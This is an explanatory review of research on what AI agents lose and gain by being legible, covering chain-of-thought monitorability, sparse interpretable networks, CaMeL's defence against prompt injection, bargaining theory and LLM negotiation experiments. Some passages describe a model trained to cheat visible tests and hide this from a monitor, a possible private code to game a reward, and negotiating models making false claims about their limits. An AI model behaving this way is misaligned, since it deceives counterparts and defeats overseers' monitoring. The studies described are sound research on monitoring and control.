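Another agent could read a model's chain of thought without a translator, but the text might be less useful than it looks. Developers mostly train models to reach correct answers, not to show every step, so a strong model may skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this on about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission tests. The researchers cut each piece off at various points, gave the first part to a much weaker model, and let that model finish the problem. A model's reasoning scores well if weaker models often reach the right answer from it, averaged over the cut-off points.

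More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but came 11th out of 12 for usefulness. There were exceptions to this pattern. Kimi-K2-Thinking was joint third for accuracy and came first for usefulness, so a strong model can write reasoning that weaker models can use. Magistral-Small was below average on accuracy and came last for usefulness.

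Several of the most useful models write a lot. Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B averaged roughly 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per problem, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B, which came seventh. The correlation with accuracy is still −0.37 after adjusting for length, so length doesn't explain the link. The ranking also stayed much the same when the researchers dropped the cut-offs that already contained the answer, so it isn't just a result of some models stating the answer early.

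This study compares finished models from different developers, which differ in many ways besides legibility, so it can't show what any one model would lose by writing more clearly. It also uses only problems that all the large models solved, which leaves out the hard problems where the strongest models have their advantage.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, further trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on problems with checkable answers. During training, they measured *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the model shows. In most tests, they planted a hint in a question and asked another model, the monitor, to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor catches, multiplied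 by the share of unaffected answers that it clears. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that is right 80% of the time on each group scores 0.64.

Monitorability and capability did not consistently move in opposite directions during training, which suggests that clear reasoning does not always reduce capability. In the smaller model, monitorability rose with capability in mathematics but often fell with it elsewhere. In the larger model, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in code. Monitorability depended more on the training data than on capability. Training on mathematics alone raised it by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then lowered it by 0.04, while training on a mixture of all the subjects raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. A final stage of training on following detailed instructions brought the larger model's best score to 0.639, compared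 with 0.542 for a mixture without it.

Some results suggested a trade-off between capability and monitorability. Letting the models write longer reasoning during training could reduce the gains in monitorability even when it improved performance, and the models' reasoning was less monitorable on harder questions. An agent may therefore be hardest to monitor on the tasks where its skill is most valuable.

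### Training a model to show its reasoning

The most direct way to measure the cost is to train a model for monitorability and see what gets worse. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this by rewarding reasoning that carries information about the output that follows it. For each prompt, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for a pair is

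$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{L}\,\log\frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{average}}},$$

where L is the length of the output, P_own is the probability that the model assigns to the output after its own reasoning, and P_average is the average of the probabilities that it assigns to the same output after each of the sampled pieces of reasoning. If the reasoning is boilerplate that could precede any output, the two are equal and the reward is zero. If an output of one token has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69.

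A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, such as starting with "Well" whenever it is about to cheat. To discourage this, the researchers penalise the model when the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs, so words have to keep roughly their earlier meaning.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow. On graduate-level science questions, its monitorability, as rated by another model on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training for monitorability then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. Performance on the mathematics and on a broad test of knowledge stayed the same or improved. The training did lengthen the reasoning,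 and rewarding the model just for longer reasoning worked about as well in this experiment.

In a second experiment, length was not enough. The researchers used a model that had learned to write programs that pass the visible tests without solving the task, and to hide this in its reasoning.

| | Before | After training for monitorability | After a reward for length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of reasoning, in tokens | 53 | 237 | 233 |
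| Programs that really solve the task | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating programs that a monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

By this measure K is negative, since the model became both easier to monitor and much better at its job. But the researchers had deliberately chosen a badly behaved model, and most of the improvement came from replacing cheating programs with correct ones it could already write, so a well-behaved agent has less to gain. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating programs, which a partner with money at stake would probably not accept.

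For models without such damage, the effect on reasoning length varied. On one set of harmful requests, the reasoning became about a tenth shorter while monitors got better at predicting whether the reply would be safe. On questions of ethical judgement, the reasoning almost doubled, from 33 to 61 sentences.

### The workings of the network

Reasoning text can leave out what drives a decision, so an inspector would rather understand the network itself. Today's language models are *transformers*, networks whose layers alternate between attention, which moves information between words, and feed-forward units, which process each word separately. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit connects to thousands of others, and few units have a meaning that anyone can state.

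*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained at OpenAI with far fewer connections than usual. After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) and change the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. For each of 20 simple Python programming tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then remove parts of the network until only the smallest circuit that can still do the task is left.

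These circuits are about 16 times smaller than the ones in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections, and the researchers can explain all of it. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would weaken the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly, which it did. An inspector would want this kind of knowledge because it covers inputs that nobody has tried.

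A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same capability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues think better training methods and software could reduce this considerably, but they don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. Making a sparse model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both capability and readability, but readability becomes hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

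Later work has improved the explanations more than it has reduced the computation needed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can each be explained separately. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, sparse training still needs substantially more computation than ordinary training and runs into difficulty at the same size. An agent that costs 100 times as much as its rivals for the same work would need an enormous gain from trust to make up for it.

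Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, tries a change that needs far fewer resources. Each signal inside the network must lie between 0 and 1 so that it can represent how strongly a feature is present. Units then combine pairs of signals, A and B, by simple logic. A × B is high when both features are present, and A × (1 − B) is high when A is present and B is not. This adds no parameters. Oskin compared readable models with a conventional one of the same size, 125 million parameters, on predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and on telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (BLiMP). In the readable model in this table, a quarter of the feed-forward units use this logic.

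| Model | Passes through the training data | LAMBADA | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1 | 25.4% | 80.7% |
| Readable | 1 | 24.7% | 80.6% |
| Conventional | 2 | 27.5% | 82.3% |
| Readable | 2 | 26.4% | 80.9% |

Oskin reads this as parity because the differences are small and each result comes from a single training run. That is reasonable after one pass, but after two the conventional model is ahead on both tests. Its perplexity on LAMBADA (a measure of prediction error) is 78, compared with 98 for the readable model. The difference could be chance, but a real loss of capability that grows with training would produce the same pattern. Only repeated runs and larger models could settle the question.

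The readable model is only partly readable. About two-thirds of its attention signals, mostly in the early layers, hardly change with the input, so an inspector can learn very little from them.

The follow-up, Oskin (2026), *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, shows how easily a poor training method can look like an unavoidable cost. To make signals easy to read, Oskin adds a penalty of v(1 − v) for each signal v, which is zero only when v is 0 or 1. If a signal has mean μ across many inputs, its average penalty is

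$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v).$$

A useful signal that is 1 for half the inputs and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for a signal stuck at 0, and getting stuck is easier. In a model with only logical feed-forward units, 2% of the feed-forward signals ended up both decisive and responsive to the input, and perplexity on LAMBADA rose to 240, compared with 153 when those signals carried no penalty. Perplexity fell to 144 when Oskin added a second penalty for signals that vary too little, so the damage came from the method of training for readability rather than from readability itself.

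The most readable version lets each feed-forward unit mix logical and conventional computation. In this version, 78% of the feed-forward signals and 50% of the attention signals are decisive and responsive, but only 39% of the feed-forward units produce something a person can name. This version scores 23.2% on LAMBADA, about two points below the conventional model in the first paper after one pass. Training also becomes unstable when more than about half of the feed-forward layer is purely logical.

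These models are tiny by current standards, and no one tried to establish from their internals how they would treat another agent. DUPOC would need a proof of that, which requires far more than a list of features that a person can name.

### Plans and actions

An inspector may not need to understand the network if something outside it limits what the agent can do. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that use tools such as email or databases, sets such limits to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan from it, while a second model handles outside data but has no access to tools. The plan is a program written before the agent reads any outside data. That data can affect which branch runs, but it can't add steps.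 Anyone who reads the program therefore knows every sequence of tools that the agent might use.

The survey describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unrestricted agent, but a later test was less favourable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 112 multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. When every agent used CaMeL, success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 percentage points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. If a completed task is again worth 2 points, K is about 0.43 on average and 0.27 for the two strongest models.

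The researchers also tested a stricter version that keeps instructions separate from outside data when one agent passes work to another. This lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Both differences are small enough to be noise. Most of the loss therefore comes from fixing each agent's plan in advance rather than from making the plans fit together.

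An ordinary agent can read a tool's reply before deciding what to do next, while CaMeL's planner has to write code for a reply it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's reply format to get reasonable results. Stronger models are better at anticipating replies, which would explain their smaller losses. If that holds, this part of K should shrink as models improve, although the trend isn't perfectly consistent across the five models.

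An agent can also make its purpose clear through its actions alone. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, give the example of a robot searching a building while its commander watches a map. If the shortest route to one room also leads towards others, the commander can't tell which room the robot is going to. A detour can make the destination clear sooner.

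In their model, the observer judges how well the actions so far fit each possible goal. The fit is the length of the shortest plan for that goal, divided by the length of the shortest plan for it that includes the observed actions. If the shortest route to room A takes 10 steps and the robot's moves so far lie on such a route, the fit is 1. If room B was 8 steps away but would now take 16 in total, its fit is 0.5, and the observer considers room A more likely. The researchers generated up to 200 plans for each problem and picked the one that made the true goal clearest on average over its steps. These are some of the results when the observer sees every action:

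| Problem | Legibility, relative to the shortest plan | Length, relative to the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 |

The clearest plan was 1.54 times as legible as the shortest plan and 2.09 times as long, averaged over all nine types of problem and over observers who miss some of the actions. The last gains in legibility added the most length. With only 50 plans to choose from, legibility was 1.31 times as high for 1.36 times the length, so the extra 150 plans added 0.23 to legibility and 0.73 to length. A strong penalty on length brought the plans back to their original length but removed nearly all of the gain, leaving legibility at 1.01 times its original level.

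An agent could avoid the detour by announcing its goal, as the robot in the example also does. But a dishonest agent can easily announce a false goal, while steps that would make no sense for any other goal are at least some evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

### Which losses are inherent

Checkable agents are a subset of all possible agents, so the best checkable agent cannot be more capable than the best agent overall. It could be equally capable, but the size of any gap depends on what the check requires.

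Some capability losses follow directly from requiring an agent to be checkable. If the shortest plan leaves the goal unclear, any clearer plan must be at least as long, however the agent is trained. CaMeL guarantees that outside data cannot add new steps, so the agent must do worse on tasks where the right next step depends on something nobody could have anticipated. Better planners can reduce the loss on other tasks. Explanations written for a weaker reader also take some computation, even if they don't reduce accuracy.

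The loss of accuracy in prover-verifier games seems to come mostly from the training method, because a separate translator nearly eliminates it, at least on easy mathematics. The collapse in Oskin's early models was also a training problem. The results on reasoning text point the same way, since training data affected monitorability substantially and capability had no consistent relationship with it. Immature methods explain part of the disadvantage of sparse networks, but Gao and colleagues attribute the rest to fundamental limits on how efficiently such networks can run.

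None of these studies measures how much capability an agent loses when it is made legible to a rival. The readers are small verifiers, weaker models that try to finish the same problem, monitors, researchers, and observers who want to know the agent's goal. A rival might look for weaknesses as well as reassurance, and it would have reason to suspect that the agent had prepared its explanation to mislead. Satisfying a rival could therefore reduce capability more than these experiments suggest. It could also reduce it less, because a rival deciding whether to cooperate needs to know only how the agent will treat it and can ignore the agent's mathematics and most of its network. None of the studies measured the capability lost by making only that clear.

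## What a readable agent loses and gains in bargaining

Trust can make a deal possible, but the two sides still have to divide its value. B, the bargaining loss in the earlier comparison, can be a gain instead, depending on what the other side reads. Agents usually lose by exposing private facts, and they can lose every round of a game by exposing their random choices, but they may gain by exposing a commitment.

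### Private facts

Suppose a seller with no costs names a price, which the buyer accepts or refuses. Half of all buyers value the item at 100 and the other half at 60. If the seller can't tell them apart, asking 100 earns 50 on average because only half of buyers accept, while asking 60 always earns 60, so the seller asks 60. High-value buyers then gain 40 and low-value buyers gain nothing, an average of 20.

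Suppose the seller can read the buyer's program, including how much the buyer values the item. The seller asks each buyer for exactly that amount, so no buyer keeps any surplus. B is 20 on average and 40 for the high-value buyer.

When a seller doesn't know how much a buyer values a good, the buyer can keep part of the gain from the sale, which economists call an *information rent*. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) describes the two extremes for a monopolist. Buyers keep some rent if the seller knows only the distribution of their values, but if the seller knows each buyer's value, every worthwhile sale goes ahead and the seller takes the whole gain.

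Reading buyers can also save a sale that would otherwise fail. Suppose buyers are equally likely to value the good at 100 or 40. An uninformed seller asks 100, which earns 50 on average, rather than 40, which earns only 40, so low-value buyers go without. A seller who can read buyers sells to all of them, which adds 20 to the average gain from trade, but the seller takes all of it.

| Buyer's value | Can the seller read it? | Price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
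|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 60 | No | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 100 or 60 | Yes | The buyer's value | 80 | 0 |
| 100 or 40 | No | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 or 40 | Yes | The buyer's value | 70 | 0 |

With values of 100 and 40, B is zero, because the buyer had no rent to lose. Buyers could do better if the seller learned only a little about them. Suppose the seller knows only which of two groups each buyer belongs to, and one group contains all the low-value buyers and two-thirds of the high-value buyers. High-value buyers make up 40% of this mixed group, so asking it for 100 earns 40 on average, the same as asking for 40. If the seller asks the mixed group for 40, everyone in it buys. The seller still averages 50 across both groups, and buyers now keep 20 on average.

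Bergemann and colleagues prove that giving a seller partial information about buyers can produce any division of the gains from trade in which buyers don't lose, the seller earns at least as much as with no information, and the total doesn't exceed what is available. But a single buyer can't arrange this, because chance decides which high-value buyers join the group offered a low price, and each of them would prefer to be in it.

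An inspection that establishes trust in an agent may also expose its private facts. Suppose that in the first sale the buyer pays after delivery and the seller refuses to deal with any buyer it can't inspect. An opaque buyer then gets nothing. A buyer that could show that it will pay while hiding everything else would keep 20 on average, so G = 20. If the inspection also exposes the buyer's value, B = 20 too, and the buyer gains nothing by being legible, even if legibility doesn't reduce its capability and it pays nothing for inspection.

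The rent also depends on how many other buyers stay opaque. Suppose the payment problem is gone and the seller offers a small discount to any buyer that lets it verify a value of 60. Once more than a third of the low-value buyers accept, enough of the remaining buyers have high values that the seller earns more by asking them all for 100. High-value buyers then lose their rent even though they stayed opaque, and the remaining low-value buyers must let the seller verify their value to get the item at all. An opaque buyer then has no advantage over a legible one, but only because it has lost its rent too.

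### Random choices

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. A program that picks each side with probability one half breaks even on average against any opponent. It can safely publish this rule, because an opponent who knows the odds still has to guess. But if the opponent can also see the program's next random number, the program loses every round.

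Publishing the rule is safe only if the rule is good. A program that picks heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 points per round to an opponent who knows this.

Kovařík and colleagues' 2024 paper on unpredictable randomisation uses rock-paper-scissors to show that the timing of the random choice matters. If Bob's robot chooses at random when it plays, someone who reads it beforehand learns only that each action has a probability of one third. If Bob chooses at random himself and then sends a robot that can only play rock, a reader sees that it will play rock. An agent that needs to be unpredictable should therefore draw its random numbers after the inspection, from a source the inspector can't see.

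Matching pennies is a *zero-sum* game: whatever one player wins, the other loses. Kovařík and colleagues proved in 2023 that in such games, the ability to simulate the other player's exact action never leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off, however much payoff the simulator gives up to simulate. In one of their examples, one player picks one of ten numbers and the other guesses it, winning a point if the guess is right and losing one if it is wrong. The player picking the number gains 0.8 points per round on average if the guesser can't simulate it, and loses 1 point per round if the guesser can simulate it without giving up any points.

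Haggling over a price is also zero-sum if the two sides are certain to reach a deal. But in many other situations, a loss of secrecy also hurts the reader. The same paper gives the example of two partners considering a startup that would earn each of them 100. The second partner would keep their share in an account protected by a random four-letter password. The first partner could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to prison, so the money is safe.

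If the first partner can cheaply simulate the second, the first can learn the password and take the money. The second partner foresees this and turns down the startup, so both lose 100. The first partner would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use. The 2024 paper proves that in situations like this, where cooperation depends on privacy, both sides can do better if simulation reveals only the probabilities of an agent's choices.

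### Commitments

In the sale with values of 100 and 60, suppose the buyer's program provably refuses any price above 30, and nobody can change it before the sale. The seller can read everything, including the buyer's value, but can only choose between selling for 30 and not selling, so it sells for 30. The high-value buyer keeps 70 and the low-value buyer keeps 30, an average of 50. Unread buyers keep an average of 20, so B is −30.

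If an opaque buyer has the same rule, the seller doesn't know about it and asks 60, the buyer refuses, and both get nothing. The rule helps the buyer only if the seller can establish that it exists before naming a price.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) sets out this logic for people and governments, and sums it up as "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost them over $21,000, so they would refuse it. A seller who sees the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

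The seller can undo the bet by paying the third party to cancel it. Similarly, whoever can rewrite an AI agent's program can undo its commitment. A seller who expects the owner to give in and send a new version has little reason to accept 30. Schelling also considered human bargaining agents whose instructions the other side can see and nobody can easily change. A readable program comes close to this if its owner can't alter it in time.

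In a small game from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, being readable helps for the same reason. Each cell gives the reader's payoff first.

| | The readable agent plays left | The readable agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **The reader plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that the reader can't read the agent. Playing left is better for the agent whatever the reader does, so the reader expects left and plays down. The reader gets 2 and the agent gets 1. The agent wants the reader to believe it will play right, but if the reader believed this and played up, the agent would do better by playing left.

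If the reader can simulate the agent, it sees the agent's action and plays its best response. The agent then gets 1 from left and 2 from right, so it plays right. The reader plays up and gets 1. Being readable raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the reader's from 2 to 1.

The reader is worse off even though simulation is free and optional. Ignoring what it sees doesn't help, because up is still its best response to an agent that plays right. The old outcome remains possible, but any chance that the agent will play right by mistake undermines it. The reader then gains by checking, and once the reader checks, the agent gains by playing right on purpose.

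A small penalty for simulating the agent doesn't help the reader. If each simulation lowers the reader's payoff by 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which the reader simulates the agent half the time and otherwise plays up, while the agent plays left 10% of the time. The agent's average payoff is still 2, and the reader's is 0.9.

The reader's best defence is never to read the agent, and to make sure the agent knows this. Schelling noticed that being unable to receive messages can be an advantage, because a commitment can't deter someone who never learns of it. In the sale, a seller's program might never read the buyer and always ask 60. A buyer whose rule is to pay no more than 30 then gets nothing, so it should drop the rule. But this works only if the seller is legible enough for the buyer to know that it never reads. Otherwise the buyer may keep its rule, and both lose the sale.

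Both sides can also commit before either sees what the other has done. Schelling imagines bargaining by letter, where each side is bound by its offer as soon as it signs. If the letters cross, both sides are bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale.

For example, suppose an item is worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and two flexible programs would split the gain evenly. If only one program commits to taking 70, the other gets 30. If both commit, both get nothing. When neither can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each commits 40% of the time. They lose the sale 16% of the time, and each averages 42 instead of 50. If only one program is readable, it can safely commit to taking 70, since the other will see the commitment and accept 30.

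A commitment can also go wrong when the agent knows too little about the other side. If the seller's costs turn out to be 35, a buyer that has committed to paying no more than 30 has ruled out any deal.

The seller needs to verify only that the buyer's program refuses any price above 30. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a conditional commitment, such as DUPOC's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments require players to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

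Readability also makes an agent a better target for threats, because anyone can check beforehand whether it would give in.

### Negotiations between language models

In theory, then, an agent whose price limit the other side can read should get a worse deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with five language models and found that the readable agent got a better deal. Two copies of a model bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides named a price and sent a message. If the buyer offered at least what the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint.

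The researchers told each side either the other's exact limit or only the range it came from. The table gives each side's share of the available gain when neither limit was revealed, and when only that side's limit was revealed.

| Model | Buyer's share, both limits hidden | Buyer's share, buyer's limit visible | Seller's share, both limits hidden | Seller's share, seller's limit visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
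| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% | 60% | 64% |

The readable side gained between 5 and 21 percentage points in each of the ten comparisons. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, so failed deals explain very little of the gain.

The agents that could see the other side's limit tried to use this advantage, often by sending misleading messages about their own limits, but they opened more softly and conceded more than they did when both limits were visible. The agents that couldn't see the other side's limit opened boldly, and in about two-thirds of negotiations their first offer was beyond what the other side could accept. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, citing Schelling, compare this ignorance to a commitment to a tough position. When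 they removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's hardly changed, so most of the effect seems to come from the offers themselves.

This advantage may not last, because agents can learn to exploit what they read. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer that can see the seller's limit. With two training methods, its share against an untrained seller rose by 34 and 37 percentage points when it could see the limit, but by only 14 and 10 points when neither side could see the other's. Some of this difference probably reflects the conditions the model trained under, and the untrained version had not shown the reversal. Still, a developer who makes an agent readable because today's models are soft bargainers is taking a risk.

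The effect of being readable also depends on the rules of the negotiation. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models under different levels of disclosure. In its shortest negotiations, one side names a price and the other accepts or refuses, as in the sale above. GPT-5.1 sellers who named the price received 68.8% of the gain in completed deals when both sides knew only that a profitable price existed, and 97.3% when both knew the exact cost and value. When the buyer named the price, the same change in disclosure cut the seller's share from 27.4% to 0.4%. This is close to the theoretical prediction that a readable agent that can't make a counteroffer gets almost none of the gain.

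Knowing the other side's limit didn't help much without the right to name the price. In these short negotiations, sellers who alone knew both figures gained in all ten models when they made the offer. When the buyer made it, the sellers' gains stayed the same or fell in nine of the ten. The buyers also knew less in this condition, since nobody told them whether a profitable price existed. With six messages and full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers received 74.5% when they started and 32.6% when the buyer did, so the chance to reply somewhat protected the readable side. But Grok 4.7 sellers received 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when the buyer did.

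Agents did worse in auctions when their private facts were exposed, as theory predicts. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and everyone already knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. In all four models tested, the sellers' share fell when only the buyers learned the exact figures and rose when only the sellers learned them.

In the main auction experiment, giving everyone the exact figures often hurt both sides. Sellers asked for more, buyers mostly offered less, and profitable trades fell through. Total gains dropped for nine of the ten models, and for Claude Opus 5.5 they fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum.

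Knowing the other side's exact values helped agents when a good deal was hard to find. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, two agents swapped goods that they valued differently. With ten types of goods, GPT-5.1 pairs achieved 63.8% of the possible gain when they knew only how the other side ranked the goods, and 80.4% when they knew the exact values. Nine of the ten models improved with exact values. With two types, a ranking was usually enough to find a good swap, and knowing exact values could lead agents to push for a larger share. GPT-6 Sol's total gain fell from 97.7% with rankings to 90.8% with exact values. In the markets where the second agent had more room to push for a larger share, it gained 11.1 percentage points while the first agent lost 22.5.

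The best evidence of what a readable agent loses against a hard bargainer comes from *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026). Liu built a scripted opponent that, once the agent reveals its limit, offers exactly that limit and nothing better. The score is 0 for a deal at the limit and 1 for the best deal a faithful agent could get. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but its average fell to 0.00 after Liu added a single sentence stating its limit.

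Liu then added a similar sentence to the first message of two small language models. Among negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, and in which the model had not already revealed its limit, the score fell by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other. Many models reveal their limits even without such a sentence. Across 17 open-weight models, the share of negotiations in which the model stated its limit ranged from 2% to 80%. One model seeking a refund from an internet provider asked for $165 but said it would accept $145, and it got $145. Liu notes that the scripted opponent is harsher than today's language models, so these losses are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

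In all of these experiments, one negotiator learns facts about the other, such as its limits and values. None tests what happens to the price when one negotiator can read the other's program, instructions or chain of thought. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models submit programs that read each other, but those programs don't haggle over a price. The claim that an agent gains from a readable commitment therefore rests on theory and on examples from human bargaining.

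Readable reasoning might have prevented a failed sale in one negotiation recorded by Erdogan and colleagues. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although its private reasoning noted that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6. The buyer inferred that the seller's cost was above 25 and raised its offer only to 26, which the seller also refused, and the negotiation ended without a sale. A buyer that could read the seller's reasoning would have known that 25 would cover the seller's cost, and a deal at that price would have left the seller with 2.6 and the buyer with 1.6.

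## Which programs spread when inspection is free

The costs described so far fall on one agent in one deal. Over time, people copy the agents that earn well and abandon the rest, so the mix of agents changes. In the simplest models of this process, programs can inspect each other for free, which gives legible agents their best chance of spreading.

### Replicator dynamics

In replicator dynamics, programs meet at random and those that earn more than the average spread. Let $x_i$ be the share of program i, $f_i$ its average payoff against a random member of the population, and $\bar f$ the average payoff of everyone. Then

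$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

With the usual payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. If half the population always cooperates and half always defects, the cooperators average 0.5 and the defectors 1.5. The defectors' share grows until no cooperators are left.

If the population is split equally among cooperators, defectors and DUPOCs, cooperators and defectors average 1 point while DUPOC averages 1.33, so DUPOC grows at the expense of both. It does better than the cooperators only because they lose a point to each defector they meet and DUPOC loses nothing. Once the defectors are gone, DUPOC and the cooperators earn the same.

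### Eight programs and their matches

Duclaux and colleagues applied these dynamics to eight programs. The last three columns of the table give each program's payoff against three of the eight.

| Program | When it cooperates | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Never | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
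| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| DUPOC | If it proves that the opponent will cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CUPOD | Unless it proves that the opponent will defect | 2 | 0 | −1 |

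The researchers and an AI agent proved the outcomes of 34 of the 36 pairings, which include each program's match with its own copy, and Lean checked the proofs. They didn't run the matches because the proof searches would take far too long. The other two pairings, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot, depend on the open question about failure certificates. For instance, DBot cooperates with DUPOC only because DUPOC searches for a proof that DefectBot will cooperate and doesn't find one. The main results assume that DUPOC can't prove within its budget that this search fails.

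On that assumption, DBot, EBot and CUPOD all cooperate with DUPOC, and each gets −1 because DUPOC can't verify their cooperation and defects. DefectBot gets 0, so in a population of DUPOCs an opaque cooperator does worse than an obvious defector.

### Three groups of equilibria

The equilibria of this game fall into three groups.

| Group | Population | Chance that both players cooperate | Average payoff |
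|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DUPOC, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot, alone or with up to 1/3 OBot | 0% | 0 |

DUPOC is the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and its share is always at least 1/9. This minimum follows from the payoffs. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from TitForTatBot or DUPOC, so it would earn more than 2 if CooperateBot's share were above 2/3. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DUPOC. With CooperateBot at 2/3 and TitForTatBot at a share t, OBot stays out only if

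$$2\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + 3t \le 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad t \le \tfrac{2}{9}.$$

That leaves DUPOC with at least 1/9 of the population. This minimum rises as CooperateBot's share falls, reaching 1/3 when only DUPOC and TitForTatBot are present. A fairly small minority of programs that inspect others can therefore protect a majority that never inspects.

### Where populations end up

Duclaux and colleagues started 1,000 simulated populations from random mixtures of the eight programs, and all reached full cooperation. In 955, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC all survived. DUPOC survived with TitForTatBot in 30, alone in eight, and with CooperateBot in seven. DUPOC's final share ranged from 15% to 100%.

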